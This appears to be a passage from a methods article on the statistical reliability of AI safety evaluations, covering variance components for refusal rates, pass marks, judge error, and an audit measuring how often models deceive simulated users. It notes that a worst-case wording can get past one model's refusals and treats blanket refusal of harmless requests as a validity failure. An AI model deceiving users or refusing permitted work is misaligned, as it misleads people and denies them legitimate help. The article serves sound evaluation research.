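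Two refusal benchmarks don't fit this picture. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer also consist of harmful requests, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that AdvBench belonged with a health benchmark and Do-Not-Answer with TruthfulQA. The groups also differ in how answers were scored. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the strictness group, text matching scored both in the contextual-harm group, and smaller specialised models scored the two in the truthfulness group. Some of the apparent separation into three kinds of safety could therefore come from the scoring methods. Rescoring all the stored answers to the refusal benchmarks with one judge would show how much does, without any new answers from the 134 models.

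## How many wordings, spellings, templates and seeds are enough

No published study appears to have crossed wording, spelling, template and seed in one generalizability analysis of refusals. The studies described so far varied one or two of these at a time, on different models and with different judges, so an evaluator can't simply combine their figures. An example with invented variance components can still show how to calculate the number of calls needed, but its results are only illustrative.

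### A constructed evaluation

An evaluator wants to know how often a model refuses each request on a list. Each request has its own wordings, so wordings are nested within requests. Every request uses the same spellings (for example correct text, doubled letters and missing spaces) and the same templates, so both are crossed with requests. The software samples the answers, so a new seed can change the result. Because one judge labels everything, the scores apply only to that judge's labels.

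The model for a single score is

X = μ + ν(r) + ν(w:r) + ν(s) + ν(rs) + ν(t) + ν(rt) + ε

where r is the request, w the wording, s the spelling and t the template. The remainder ε contains the effect of the seed and any interaction that has no term of its own, such as one wording working unusually well in one template.

| Source | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Request | 0.100 |
| Wording within request | 0.022 |
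| Spelling | 0.001 |
| Request by spelling | 0.005 |
| Template | 0.007 |
| Request by template | 0.015 |
| Remainder, including seed | 0.050 |

The components add up to 0.200, which is the variance of 0/1 scores when the refusal rate is about 72%. The remainder is close to the run variance of 0.06 estimated earlier for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1. The template component corresponds to a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. This standard deviation was larger for three models and smaller for the two Claude models in the system-prompt test by Weidener and colleagues.

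### From components to a formula

Suppose the evaluator runs each request in every combination of n(w) wordings, n(s) spellings and n(t) templates, with n(k) seeds per combination. The request's score is the mean of all the answers.

Averaging divides the variance from each source of error by the number of different levels of that source in the mean. With four wordings, the mean contains four independent wording effects, so wording contributes 0.022/4 to its variance, no matter how many templates or seeds the evaluator adds. Only the remainder takes a new value in every call, so only its variance is divided by the total number of calls.

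Absolute error also includes the main effects of spelling and template, which shift all requests together. Each has the same divisor as its interaction with requests, so the two can be added: 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.006 for spelling, and 0.007 + 0.015 = 0.022 for templates. The result is

absolute error = 0.022/n(w) + 0.006/n(s) + 0.022/n(t) + 0.050/[n(w) × n(s) × n(t) × n(k)]

Φ = 0.100 / (0.100 + absolute error)

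### Comparing designs

| Wordings | Spellings | Templates | Seeds | Calls per request | Φ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

With a single call, half of the variance in the scores is error. Running one wording with ten seeds raises Φ to 0.65, but running ten wordings with one seed each raises it to 0.74 for the same number of calls. Ten wordings do better because each comes with a new seed, so averaging over them reduces the error from both wording and seed.

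Adding seeds cannot raise Φ above 0.67. Unlimited seeds would remove the remainder but leave 0.022 + 0.006 + 0.022 = 0.050 of error, so Φ would be 0.100/0.150 = 0.67. The number of seeds needed rises steeply near that limit. Three seeds are enough for a Φ of 0.60, but 0.65 takes 13 and 0.66 takes 33.

Anand found the same pattern in MT-Bench, where adding questions cannot remove the error from relying on one judge. Under the benchmark's own scoring instructions, a single judge needs 77 questions to reach a coefficient of 0.75 and 209 to reach 0.78. More questions can't raise it to 0.80, because the ceiling is 0.798. Anand also compared ways to divide a fixed budget between questions, judges and repeated runs, and found that a single run per combination was best at every budget he examined.

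The ceiling of 0.67 is optimistic because it assumes the whole remainder is noise between runs. If half of it were interactions, such as a wording that fails only in one template, more seeds would not reduce that half. Ten seeds would then give a Φ of 0.56 instead of 0.65, and the ceiling would be 0.57. Seeds also help less at low temperature. *The Instability of Safety* found that labels flipped much less often at temperature 0 than at temperature 1. If the remainder in this example were 0.010, one call would give a Φ of 0.63 and ten seeds would give only 0.66.

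The smallest fully crossed design that reaches a reliability of 0.80 uses 12 calls per request, and the smallest that reaches 0.90 uses 72. Even with 72 calls, the standard error for a single request is 0.11. If the model refused a request in 75% of those calls, the request's universe score could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 96%.

### A new wording, spelling and template for every call

Crossed designs are expensive because they reuse conditions. Twelve calls with four wordings and three templates contain only four independent wording effects and three independent template effects. If every call instead draws a new wording, a new spelling and a new template, all four error terms shrink with the number of calls n, and the absolute error is 0.100/n. Because the request component is also 0.100,

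Φ = 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.100/n) = n/(n + 1)

| Calls per request | Φ, everything new | Φ, only the seed new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Four calls now do nearly as well as the crossed design with twelve, and nine do as well as the one with 72. The simple form n/(n + 1) depends on signal and error happening to be equal for one call. In general, the number of calls needed is

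n = [Φ / (1 − Φ)] × (error variance of one call / request variance)

This is another form of the Spearman–Brown formula. Its forecast is correct here, unlike in Brennan's writing test, because every call samples every source of error afresh.

An evaluator can't use a new template for each of nine calls if only five templates exist, but using new conditions where possible still helps. With six wordings, six templates and one spelling, the evaluator can send each wording through a different template. Those six calls give a Φ of 0.82, slightly better than the twelve crossed calls.

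### Why the pilot should still be crossed

The D study can use a nested design only because the components are already known. If every call in the G study had used new conditions, the analyst would have found only a request component of 0.100 and a single error component of 0.100. Those two numbers would be enough to calculate n/(n + 1), but not to tell whether the error came from templates, wordings or seeds.

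The analyst needs that information for any other design. For example, a company whose product has one system prompt can treat its template as fixed, like the bank described earlier. For one call,

Φ = (0.100 + 0.015) / (0.115 + 0.022 + 0.006 + 0.050) = 0.60

With four wordings through that template, the company reaches 0.83, while someone evaluating the model for general use reaches only 0.68 from the same four answers. Calculating either figure requires a G study that put the same requests through the same templates, because no other design separates the effect a template has on all requests from its effect on particular ones.

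*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, the essay-scoring study mentioned earlier, compares D-study projections with the coefficients that actual subsets of its scoring programs achieve. This check is useful because the projected number of levels needed can exceed the number anyone has, and the projection assumes that new levels would vary as much as the old ones. An evaluator with ten templates could make the same comparison by recalculating Φ for different sets of three.

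### A thousand requests through one template

A design that works well for measuring refusal on a single request can work poorly for estimating the model's overall refusal rate. If every request uses the same template, that template shifts the whole rate, as the single shared style did in the earlier example.

With 1,000 requests, one call each and one template, the variance of the overall rate is

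0.007 + 0.193/1,000 = 0.0072

if the spelling varies from request to request. The standard error is the square root, or 8.5 percentage points. If all the requests also share one spelling, it is 9.1. The usual formula divides the total variance of 0.200 by 1,000 and gives 1.4 points, so it understates the uncertainty about sixfold.

Dividing the same 1,000 requests between several templates costs no additional calls.

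| Templates | Requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8.5 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 1,000, with 200 per template | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000, with 100 per template | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 1,000, with 50 per template | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000, each with its own template | 1.4 points |

The usual formula is right only in the last row, where no two answers share a template. The design with four wordings and three templates, which gave each request a Φ of 0.81, would take 12,000 calls and give the overall rate a standard error of 5.9 points. One thousand calls spread over ten templates would give a smaller standard error.

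Adding requests with a single template can make a misleading interval worse, because the interval narrows around a rate that applies only to that template. Messing showed this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using model judges to choose between pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. He calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. The intervals included the average over all his judges and prompts about 95% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

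Messing found a similar problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public ranking of models that carry out tasks on a computer. The ranking's intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When he added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the programs that supply a model's system prompt and tools, the intervals overlapped in all 16 pairs. A harness plays much the same role as a template in a refusal test.

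### A decision study of AI preferences

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, published by Jason Hung in August 2026, shows in real data the same difference between new conditions and repeated runs. Hung examined whether a model's apparent preferences depend on how researchers ask about them, using 15 outcomes that could matter to an AI system's welfare, such as being shut down, losing its memory between conversations or being able to leave a distressing exchange.

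Hung put all 15 to eight models in five prompt formats, which he calls instruments, with five repeats each. One format asked the model to choose between two outcomes, and another asked it to predict its own choice. Two offered points for an option while increasing its stated downside, to find where the model would stop choosing it. The fifth asked directly how much of one outcome the model would trade for another.

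The object of measurement was a model's profile, meaning how it ranks the 15 outcomes relative to other models. Three components determine the generalizability coefficient: 0.0279 for differences between models' profiles that hold across instruments, 0.1963 for differences that change with the instrument, and 0.3279 for variation between repeats. With n(i) instruments and n(k) repeats, the coefficient is

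Eρ² = 0.0279 / {0.0279 + 0.1963/n(i) + 0.3279/[n(i) × n(k)]}

| Instruments | Repeats of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.516 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.347 |
| 37.5 | 5 | 0.80 |

Doubling the repeats raises the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.516. Ten instruments used once do as well as five used five times and require less than half as many scores. Unlimited repeats of the original five instruments would raise the coefficient to only 0.42.

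The estimate of 37.5 instruments to reach 0.80 is rough, because the profile component has a standard error of about 0.016 under the usual formula for balanced designs. About 24 instruments would be needed if the component were one standard error higher, and about 88 if it were one standard error lower.

The projection also assumes that new instruments would differ from one another as much as the five do on average, but some of the five are much more alike than others. Profiles from the forced choice and the self-prediction had a correlation of 0.99, and those from the two instruments that raised a cost had a correlation of 0.86. The forced choice's correlations with those two were 0.01 and −0.29. Writing more forced-choice questions would therefore help much less than the formula predicts, as would adding ten close variants of one system prompt to a refusal test.

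A single coefficient can also hide large differences between items. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, the coefficient was 0.894 for questions about human oversight and zero for four other outcomes, including weight deletion and leaving a distressing exchange. Most of the outcomes need better instruments, but the five instruments he used are enough for human oversight.

Refusals also affected the analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the calls, while five other models refused none or almost none. Together, the models refused 8.6% of the calls that used the instrument about trading one outcome for another. Claude's scored answers to that instrument were all zero, so there was no profile to analyse. Hung's method requires a score for every combination, and he had to drop Claude and two other models, so the coefficients describe only the remaining five.

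### Mean squares from yes-or-no scores

Hung used mean squares, the method from the example of four requests in four styles. Repeated runs add one more mean square, which separates the request-by-template interaction from noise. For n(r) requests crossed with n(t) templates and n(k) runs of each combination, the estimators are

σ²(run) = MS(run)

σ²(rt) = [MS(rt) − MS(run)] / n(k)

σ²(t) = [MS(t) − MS(rt)] / [n(r) × n(k)]

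σ²(r) = [MS(r) − MS(rt)] / [n(t) × n(k)]

These formulas work for both binary answers and graded scores because they use only averages and squared distances. Stanford AIMS Lab derives them for binary answers without assuming a normal distribution. Only the usual standard errors and intervals depend on normality.

Suppose a pilot for the constructed evaluation runs 50 requests through ten templates twice, for a total of 1,000 calls. Each request has one wording and one spelling, and the remainder is all noise between runs. The table shows the mean squares the evaluator should expect and the variance components calculated from them.

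| Source | Expected mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 2.62 | (2.62 − 0.08) / 20 = 0.127 |
| Template | 0.78 | (0.78 − 0.08) / 100 = 0.007 |
| Request by template | 0.08 | (0.08 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.015 |
| Run | 0.05 | 0.050 |

Three of the components are correct, but the request component is 0.127 instead of 0.100. The extra 0.027 is the sum of the wording component (0.022) and the request-by-spelling component (0.005). This is an example of Brennan's "problem of one". Adding a second wording and a second spelling would fix it and raise the pilot to 4,000 calls.

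Estimates of small components are often negative. If the evaluator ran 50 requests once in each of two spellings, the estimated spelling component would be negative slightly more than half the time, even though its true value is 0.001. Hung interprets such estimates as a sign that the design can't distinguish the component from noise, not as proof that the component has no effect.

Replacing negative variance estimates with zero, as is conventional, makes small components too large on average. Anand therefore does so only when he reports shares of variance, and keeps the negative values when he adds up the error. The risk for a refusal test is that a researcher sees a zero for spelling, concludes that spelling doesn't matter, and stops varying it in the main evaluation.

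### Missing answers and restricted maximum likelihood

Refusal data often have gaps. A judge may fail to return a label, or a filter for paraphrases may leave three wordings of one request and five of another. The simple mean-square formulas require balanced data, and dropping incomplete cases can change which question the analysis answers, as it did when Hung lost three models.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) can use all the available scores, even when group sizes are unequal. It searches for the variance components that would make the observed scores most probable, after allowing for the average effects the evaluator treats as fixed. In standard software, it never gives a negative component. Messing used REML for his mixed models.

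Anand considers REML better for a single final analysis. He used mean squares because he had to refit the model hundreds of times to calculate intervals, and REML is much slower. With complete, balanced data, the two methods give the same variance components if no estimate is negative, so an evaluator who has planned a crossed pilot carefully loses little by using mean squares, the simpler method.

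REML doesn't correct for answers that aren't missing at random. If a judge fails to label a model's hardest requests, the remaining scores will make the model look more consistent than it is.

### Probabilities and log-odds

Mean squares and ordinary mixed models both treat a refusal as the number 1. A logistic mixed model instead adds up the effects on the log-odds scale, where P is the probability of refusal:

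log[P / (1 − P)] = μ + request + wording + spelling + template + interactions

The effects vary around zero, usually with normal distributions. In the model, each label is a random draw with probability P. Unlike an ordinary mixed model, this model can't predict a refusal rate below 0% or above 100%.

The choice of scale can change which component an effect belongs to. Suppose a template triples the odds of refusal for every request. On the log-odds scale, this is purely a main effect. On the probability scale, it looks like an interaction, because a request refused 50% of the time rises to 75%, while one refused 95% of the time rises to only 98.3%.

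Components calculated on one scale therefore shouldn't be used in a formula for the other. The constructed evaluation uses the probability scale because it measures how often the model refuses. An evaluator can still fit a logistic model, use it to predict a refusal probability for each combination of request and condition, and calculate the components from those probabilities.

Switching to log-odds matters less when few rates are close to 0% or 100%. Messing's safety labels were 94% "safe", and the switch nearly doubled the share of one interaction, as described earlier. On MMLU, an exam benchmark on which models scored about 85%, the switch barely changed the share for questions (72.2% to 71.4%), although it raised the share for prompts from 2.7% to 6.1%.

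Anyone fitting a logistic model must still decide what to treat as random. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's service as for the others. The 95% interval was 14.6 to 30.3 when they allowed for repeated use of the same prompts, and 5.7 to 77.6 when they allowed for answers from the same model being alike. The first interval is reasonable for a claim about these 19 models. The second is better for a claim about providers in general, because it reflects how few models each provider contributed.

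### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report defines two quantities, or estimands, that a benchmark score could estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model performs on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would perform on all similar questions. In generalizability theory, questions are a fixed facet for the first and a random facet for the second.

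The report's model is a generalized linear mixed model, like the logistic mixed model above. It estimates each AI model's underlying ability and each question's difficulty, treating the difficulties as random effects. It also splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 AI models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, none of which tests refusal.

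According to NIST's *New Report*, an official summary, the common practice of dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than either simpler method, but it requires more assumptions about the questions.

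In the constructed evaluation, if each of 1,000 requests gets one call with newly drawn conditions, the standard error is 1.0 point for the refusal rate on those requests and 1.4 points for the rate on all similar requests. Ten such calls per request reduce the first error to 0.3 points but the second only to 1.0, because more calls don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests.

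The summary's most useful example for refusal testing compares two sets of reasoning tasks on which the models averaged about 83%. Results for reading simple tables varied more between questions, while results for logical fallacies varied more between attempts at the same question. An average refusal rate can hide the same difference, much as it did for models A and C in the paraphrase example.

The two estimands deal only with the choice of questions. Anyone measuring refusals has to make the same decision about wordings, spellings, templates and judges, and each decision changes what the error bar covers.

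### How large a pilot?

As with wordings, the number of templates limits a pilot's precision more than the number of requests does. In the constructed evaluation, with 50 requests, four templates and two runs, the template component of 0.007 would have a standard error of about 0.0064. Increasing the requests to 250 would lower that only to 0.0058, but using ten templates with 50 requests would lower it to 0.0037. *Safety Under Scaffolding* had the same difficulty with models, because it included only five.

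With ten templates, a 95% interval for the template component would still run from about 0.003 to 0.023, so the standard error for 1,000 requests through one template could be from 6 to 15 points. That is precise enough to show that the usual 1.4 points is too low and that more templates are worth having, but not to choose between eight templates and twelve.

When a facet has very few levels, a Bayesian analysis can carry this uncertainty into the final coefficient. It starts with a range of plausible values for every component, updates them with the data, and calculates Φ for each plausible combination. Hardy and Kim used this method to obtain intervals for both reliability coefficients with only three kinds of prompt. When data are scarce, the result depends partly on the starting range, so the evaluator should report that range.

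One faulty condition can distort the results of a small pilot. One of the five prompts Messing wrote for MMLU left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before they reached a letter. He excluded the prompt because it broke his rule about answer formats. If he had kept it and scored the unfinished answers as wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance instead of 2.7%. Reading a few answers from every template before estimating anything would catch such errors.

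Reusing stored answers can also make a model look perfectly consistent. In Anand's study, the service that relayed his calls stored earlier answers and reused them, so 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first exact copies and the estimated noise between runs was zero. Anand noticed because he had recorded the identifier of every response, and copies of the same answer shared an identifier. An evaluator who ran a refusal pilot through such a service would see no difference between seeds and wrongly conclude that one answer per prompt is enough.

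The best design may also differ between topics. In the essay study, Φ fell from 0.88 for the group of essays with the least varied vocabulary to 0.84 for the group with the most varied, so the latter needed more scoring programs to reach the same target. Differences between topics were much larger in Larsen's refusal data, where copyright requests stood out. An evaluator who estimates the error variance separately for each topic can use most of the additional calls on the topics where answers vary.

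## Whether a pass or fail verdict can be trusted

Suppose a developer will release a model only if it refuses at least 95% of harmful requests, and the model refuses 970 out of 1,000. The usual binomial standard error is 0.54 percentage points, which puts the score 3.7 standard errors above the pass mark. But all 1,000 requests went through the same template. If the refusal rate varies between templates with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the full standard error is

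√(0.54² + 1.4²) = 1.5 points

and the score is only 1.33 standard errors above the mark.

The evaluator can turn that distance into a probability by treating the error as normal and assuming a flat prior, which means that every true rate was equally plausible before the test. The chance that the true rate is below 95% is then about 9%. Using more templates for the same 1,000 requests would reduce that chance if the score stayed at 97%.

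| Error included | Standard error | Chance that the true rate is below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests only | 0.54 points | 0.01% |
| Requests and one template | 1.5 points | 9% |
| Requests and two templates | 1.1 points | 4% |
| Requests and five templates | 0.8 points | 0.8% |

The normal curve allows impossible rates above 100%. Replacing it with a beta distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation but stops at 100% only raises the 9% to about 10%. The prior matters more. If similar models had refused about 94% of such requests, give or take 2 points, the 9% would become 22%.

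A second evaluation with new requests and a new template would have its own error, so it would fail the model, with a score below 95%, about 17% of the time rather than 9%. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, distinguish these two questions as classification accuracy (whether a verdict matches the true score) and classification consistency (whether a repeat of the test would give the same verdict).

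Examiners sometimes lower a pass mark to give candidates the benefit of the doubt. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (2026) lowers each pass mark by one standard error. A safety evaluator has reason to raise the pass mark instead, since passing an unsafe model is usually worse than failing a safe one. With a standard error of 1.5 points, a model would have to score 97.5% to keep the chance of wrongly passing it at 5%.

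### What KR-20 measures

Some of the statistics that classical test theory uses to judge a test need only one run and no human labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Louis Yiven Zhu checked whether they are informative about a model judge. He built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points that the answer might contain. He knew the correct label for every point because he had put the points in himself. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which points were present and returned complete labels for 180 answers, with 4.72% of the labels wrong.

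The first statistic was KR-20, a measure of internal consistency for items scored 0 or 1. With K items, where p is the share of answers that contain a given item,

KR-20 = [K / (K − 1)] × [1 − (sum of p(1 − p) over items) / (variance of total scores)]

Brennan (2003) notes in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* that KR-20 is the same as the estimated Eρ² for a crossed design with 0/1 scores, so the 0.87 for four requests in four styles, for example, is a KR-20.

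Zhu got a KR-20 of 0.5223 from the judge's labels and 0.5231 from the correct ones. These values don't measure the judge's reliability, since a perfect judge would score almost the same. KR-20 compares differences between answers with inconsistency across checklist points, and a single judge with a single instruction adds no variance of its own to either, which is Brennan's "problem of one" again.

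The near-perfect match between the two coefficients was partly luck. When Zhu added random errors to the correct labels at the judge's measured rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. The judge's actual errors clustered, so some answers got several undeserved points, which looked like a genuine difference between answers. With only 13 questions left, the 95% interval for the difference between the coefficients runs from −0.073 to 0.074.

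In his simulations, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied, even though the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate got nearly the same coefficient, 0.451 and 0.457, because the second judged a more varied set. Someone evaluating refusals could raise KR-20 in the same way by adding some requests that the model always refuses and some that it never refuses.

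### Dependability at a pass mark

Φ, the reliability coefficient for absolute scores, takes no account of where the pass mark is. A version written Φ(λ) does, where λ is the mark and μ is the mean score:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(objects) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(objects) + (μ − λ)² + absolute error variance]

Φ(λ) is the average squared distance of the true scores from the mark, divided by the same average for the observed scores. If the mark equals the mean, the term for the distance between them disappears and Φ(λ) equals Φ, as *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* points out. The further the mark is from the mean, the higher Φ(λ) gets.

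Because it lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the pass mark, Φ(λ) is easy to mistake for the probability that a verdict is correct. Take a group of models that all have a true refusal rate of 97%, with the mark at 95% and a standard error of 1.5 points. Each model would correctly pass 91% of the time, but

Φ(λ) = 2² / (2² + 1.5²) = 0.64

Φ(λ) differs from the share of consistent verdicts because it gives much more weight to scores far from the mark. Brennan derives Φ(λ) by multiplying the distances from the mark in two parallel tests, then dividing the expected product by its maximum. For the share of consistent verdicts, a pair of tests counts as 1 if both scores fall on the same side of the mark and 0 otherwise, however far away they are.

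Zhu's data show the same gap between the index and the accuracy of the verdicts. The table gives results for four possible pass marks.

| Points needed to pass | Judge's verdicts that were correct | Φ(λ), judge's labels | Φ(λ), correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 96.1% | 0.741 | 0.676 |
| 5 of 10 | 92.8% | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| 6 of 10 | 90.0% | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| 7 of 10 | 91.7% | 0.608 | 0.673 |

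Correct labels had a Φ(λ) of only 0.54 to 0.68. At the two lower marks, the judge's labels scored higher than the correct ones, probably because the judge was too generous by about half a point per answer. This moved the mean away from the low marks and towards the high ones. An evaluator who used Φ(λ) to choose a judge could pick the more biased one.

A third statistic, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, really is a probability, but it treats the checklist as a sample from a longer one. Correct labels scored 0.75 to 0.85 on it because a different ten points might have changed some verdicts. It can help show whether a pass would still be a pass with a new set of requests, but it doesn't measure the judge's mistakes.

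### What to report about the judge

Zhu recommends that evaluators describe the set of answers, including how much the answers vary, wherever they report a reliability coefficient. They should also report each coefficient's value on correct labels, which shows what a perfect judge would have scored. They should call Φ(λ) a "dependability coefficient" and not compare it with an accuracy. They should also report the judge's two error rates, with intervals that allow for related answers.

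Only the error rates describe the judge directly. Zhu's judge marked 10.4% of absent points as present and 0.1% of present points as absent, so a pass mark applied to its scores would pass too many answers. For refusals, the equivalent error rates come from human labels and are the ones used earlier to correct a recorded refusal rate.

The report should also include missing labels. With a pass mark of five points, 92.8% of verdicts were correct among the 180 answers with complete labels. Counting the other 30 answers as errors lowers the figure to 79.5%. Zhu tested only one judge on artificial answers, so these percentages may not carry over to refusals, but the argument about what the statistics measure doesn't depend on the percentages.

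### When the model refuses nearly everything

Φ falls when the objects of measurement barely differ, as in the earlier example with fifteen refusals in sixteen answers. This also applies when the objects are whole models. Suppose an evaluation measures every model's refusal rate with a standard error of 1.5 points.

| Standard deviation between models | Standard error | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 1.5 points | 0.94 |
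| 3 points | 1.5 points | 0.80 |
| 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.50 |
| 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.10 |

The measurement is equally precise in every row. Lee and Harris note more generally that reliability coefficients depend on the group tested, while the standard error changes relatively little from group to group.

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five model judges rated emotional-support conversations on nine qualities. The generalizability coefficient was above 0.80 for eight of them but only 0.60 for "safety calibration". Huang and colleagues attribute the low coefficient to scores close to the maximum rather than to disagreement between judges. Small differences between the rated models may therefore explain it: with the same amount of error, a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 requires the variance between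 models to shrink by a factor of about 2.7, which is plausible when scores are close to the maximum.

The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. When one judge rated the same conversation twice, it gave the same safety score more than 90% of the time, but this shows only that the judge's own scores were consistent. The other judges' safety scores had rank correlations of only 0.33 to 0.52 with the main judge's, which could reflect a ceiling, real disagreement, or both. The coefficient alone can't settle the question, but the error variance for each quality would help.

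The standard error is therefore the better number to report for a pass mark, but it is unreliable when there are very few failures. If a model refuses all 1,000 requests, every estimated variance component is zero and so is the standard error, which would wrongly imply that the model can never fail.

An upper bound on the failure rate is better in that case. The Clopper–Pearson method sets this bound at the failure rate that would give only a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. When there are no failures, this is the calculation behind the rule of three. The table shows the bounds for 200 requests.

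| Failures in 200 requests | Observed refusal rate | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 99% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 98% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 5.2% |

The evaluator needs at least 196 refusals out of 200 to show with this confidence that a model meets a 95% mark. The smallest test that could show this has 59 requests, all of which the model must refuse. Much stricter standards are impractical to test by sampling alone, because the number of runs needed becomes too large. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

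The method also gives a lower bound, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this bound is often zero when failures are rare, so a test with no observed failures can't show whether the model ever fails. Like the rule of three, the bounds assume independent calls, and a bound from one template applies only to that template.

### The average and the worst wording

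One objection to the above is that an average over perturbations can hide a serious weakness. Suppose two models each get 100 harmful requests in ten wordings. Model A refuses 97% of the requests under each wording. Model B refuses all of them under nine wordings but only 70% under the tenth. Both average 97% and pass a 95% threshold, but anyone who discovers the tenth wording can get past model B's refusals on 30% of the requests.

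Averages have hidden large differences. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on holding back unwanted advice, while its average over nine qualities was only 0.32 lower. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, reports a safety score that varied from 3 to 9 on a single input at temperature 0. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) tests worst-case conversations as well as average ones, partly because strong models were hard to tell apart on safety in the average ones.

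The evaluator should therefore report the refusal rate for the worst wording alongside the average. The average describes what ordinary users will encounter, while the worst rate is closer to what a determined user will find. But the lowest of several measured rates is partly due to chance. If model A's true rate is 97% in all ten wordings, its lowest observed rate will typically be about 94%. Running the worst wording again on new requests would show whether the weakness is real. Model B's 70% would stay near 70%, while model A's 94% would probably return to about 97%.

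Judge errors also accumulate across wordings. If a judge independently mislabels 2% of refusals as compliance, about 18% of requests will appear to fail in at least one of ten wordings, even if the model refused every time. A person should read the failures behind any worst-case figure. The report should also say how many wordings the evaluator tried, since adding wordings can lower the minimum but never raise it.

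### A model that refuses everything

The other objection is that a refusal score can be reliable without showing good judgment. A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would get a perfect refusal rate with any wording, template or seed, but it would be useless. In testing, reliability means that a score is consistent, while validity means that it supports the conclusion someone draws from it. If every request on the list were harmful, adding more wordings would not reveal that the model also refuses harmless requests.

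The remedy is to test harmless requests too and set a separate limit for them, such as refusing at most 5%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) tests judges that screen incoming requests. It calculates an upper bound on missed attacks from malicious examples only and keeps harmless examples in a separate set. If both sets shared one score, a gain on one could hide a loss on the other.

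Testing a model against two limits, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones, also gives two chances of a wrong verdict. If the model passes both and each pass has a 9% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 18%. The two errors may well be in opposite directions, because a template that makes the model more cautious improves its results on harmful requests but worsens them on harmless ones. An evaluator should run both sets of requests through the same templates and check whether the model fails either limit under any single template.

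### The same systems under three judges

All of these calculations require some idea of which conditions are acceptable and how much they vary. In *ASSERT*, Microsoft's audit pipeline, Fogliato and colleagues instead write down every measurement choice in a specification, then vary the choices one at a time and see how much the result changes. This is a form of multiverse analysis, which repeats a study under many defensible sets of choices.

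One study tested deception rather than refusal. A simulated user held 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, and a judge checked each whole conversation against ten criteria on deception. A conversation counted as compliant only if it met every criterion that applied. The baseline compliance rate was 82%. Repeating the conversations with the same specification gave rates of 82% to 87%, so the study treats smaller changes as noise. Asking the judge for stronger evidence before it marked a violation raised the compliance rate from about 80% to above 90%.

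Changing the judge had an even larger effect. The table shows compliance rates for three systems. For each system, all three judges labelled the same 120 conversations.

| System tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

With a pass mark of 90%, every system would pass under at least one judge and fail under at least one other. The two stricter judges of GPT-5.5 gave scores only two points apart, but those scores overstate how much they agreed, because they disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations.

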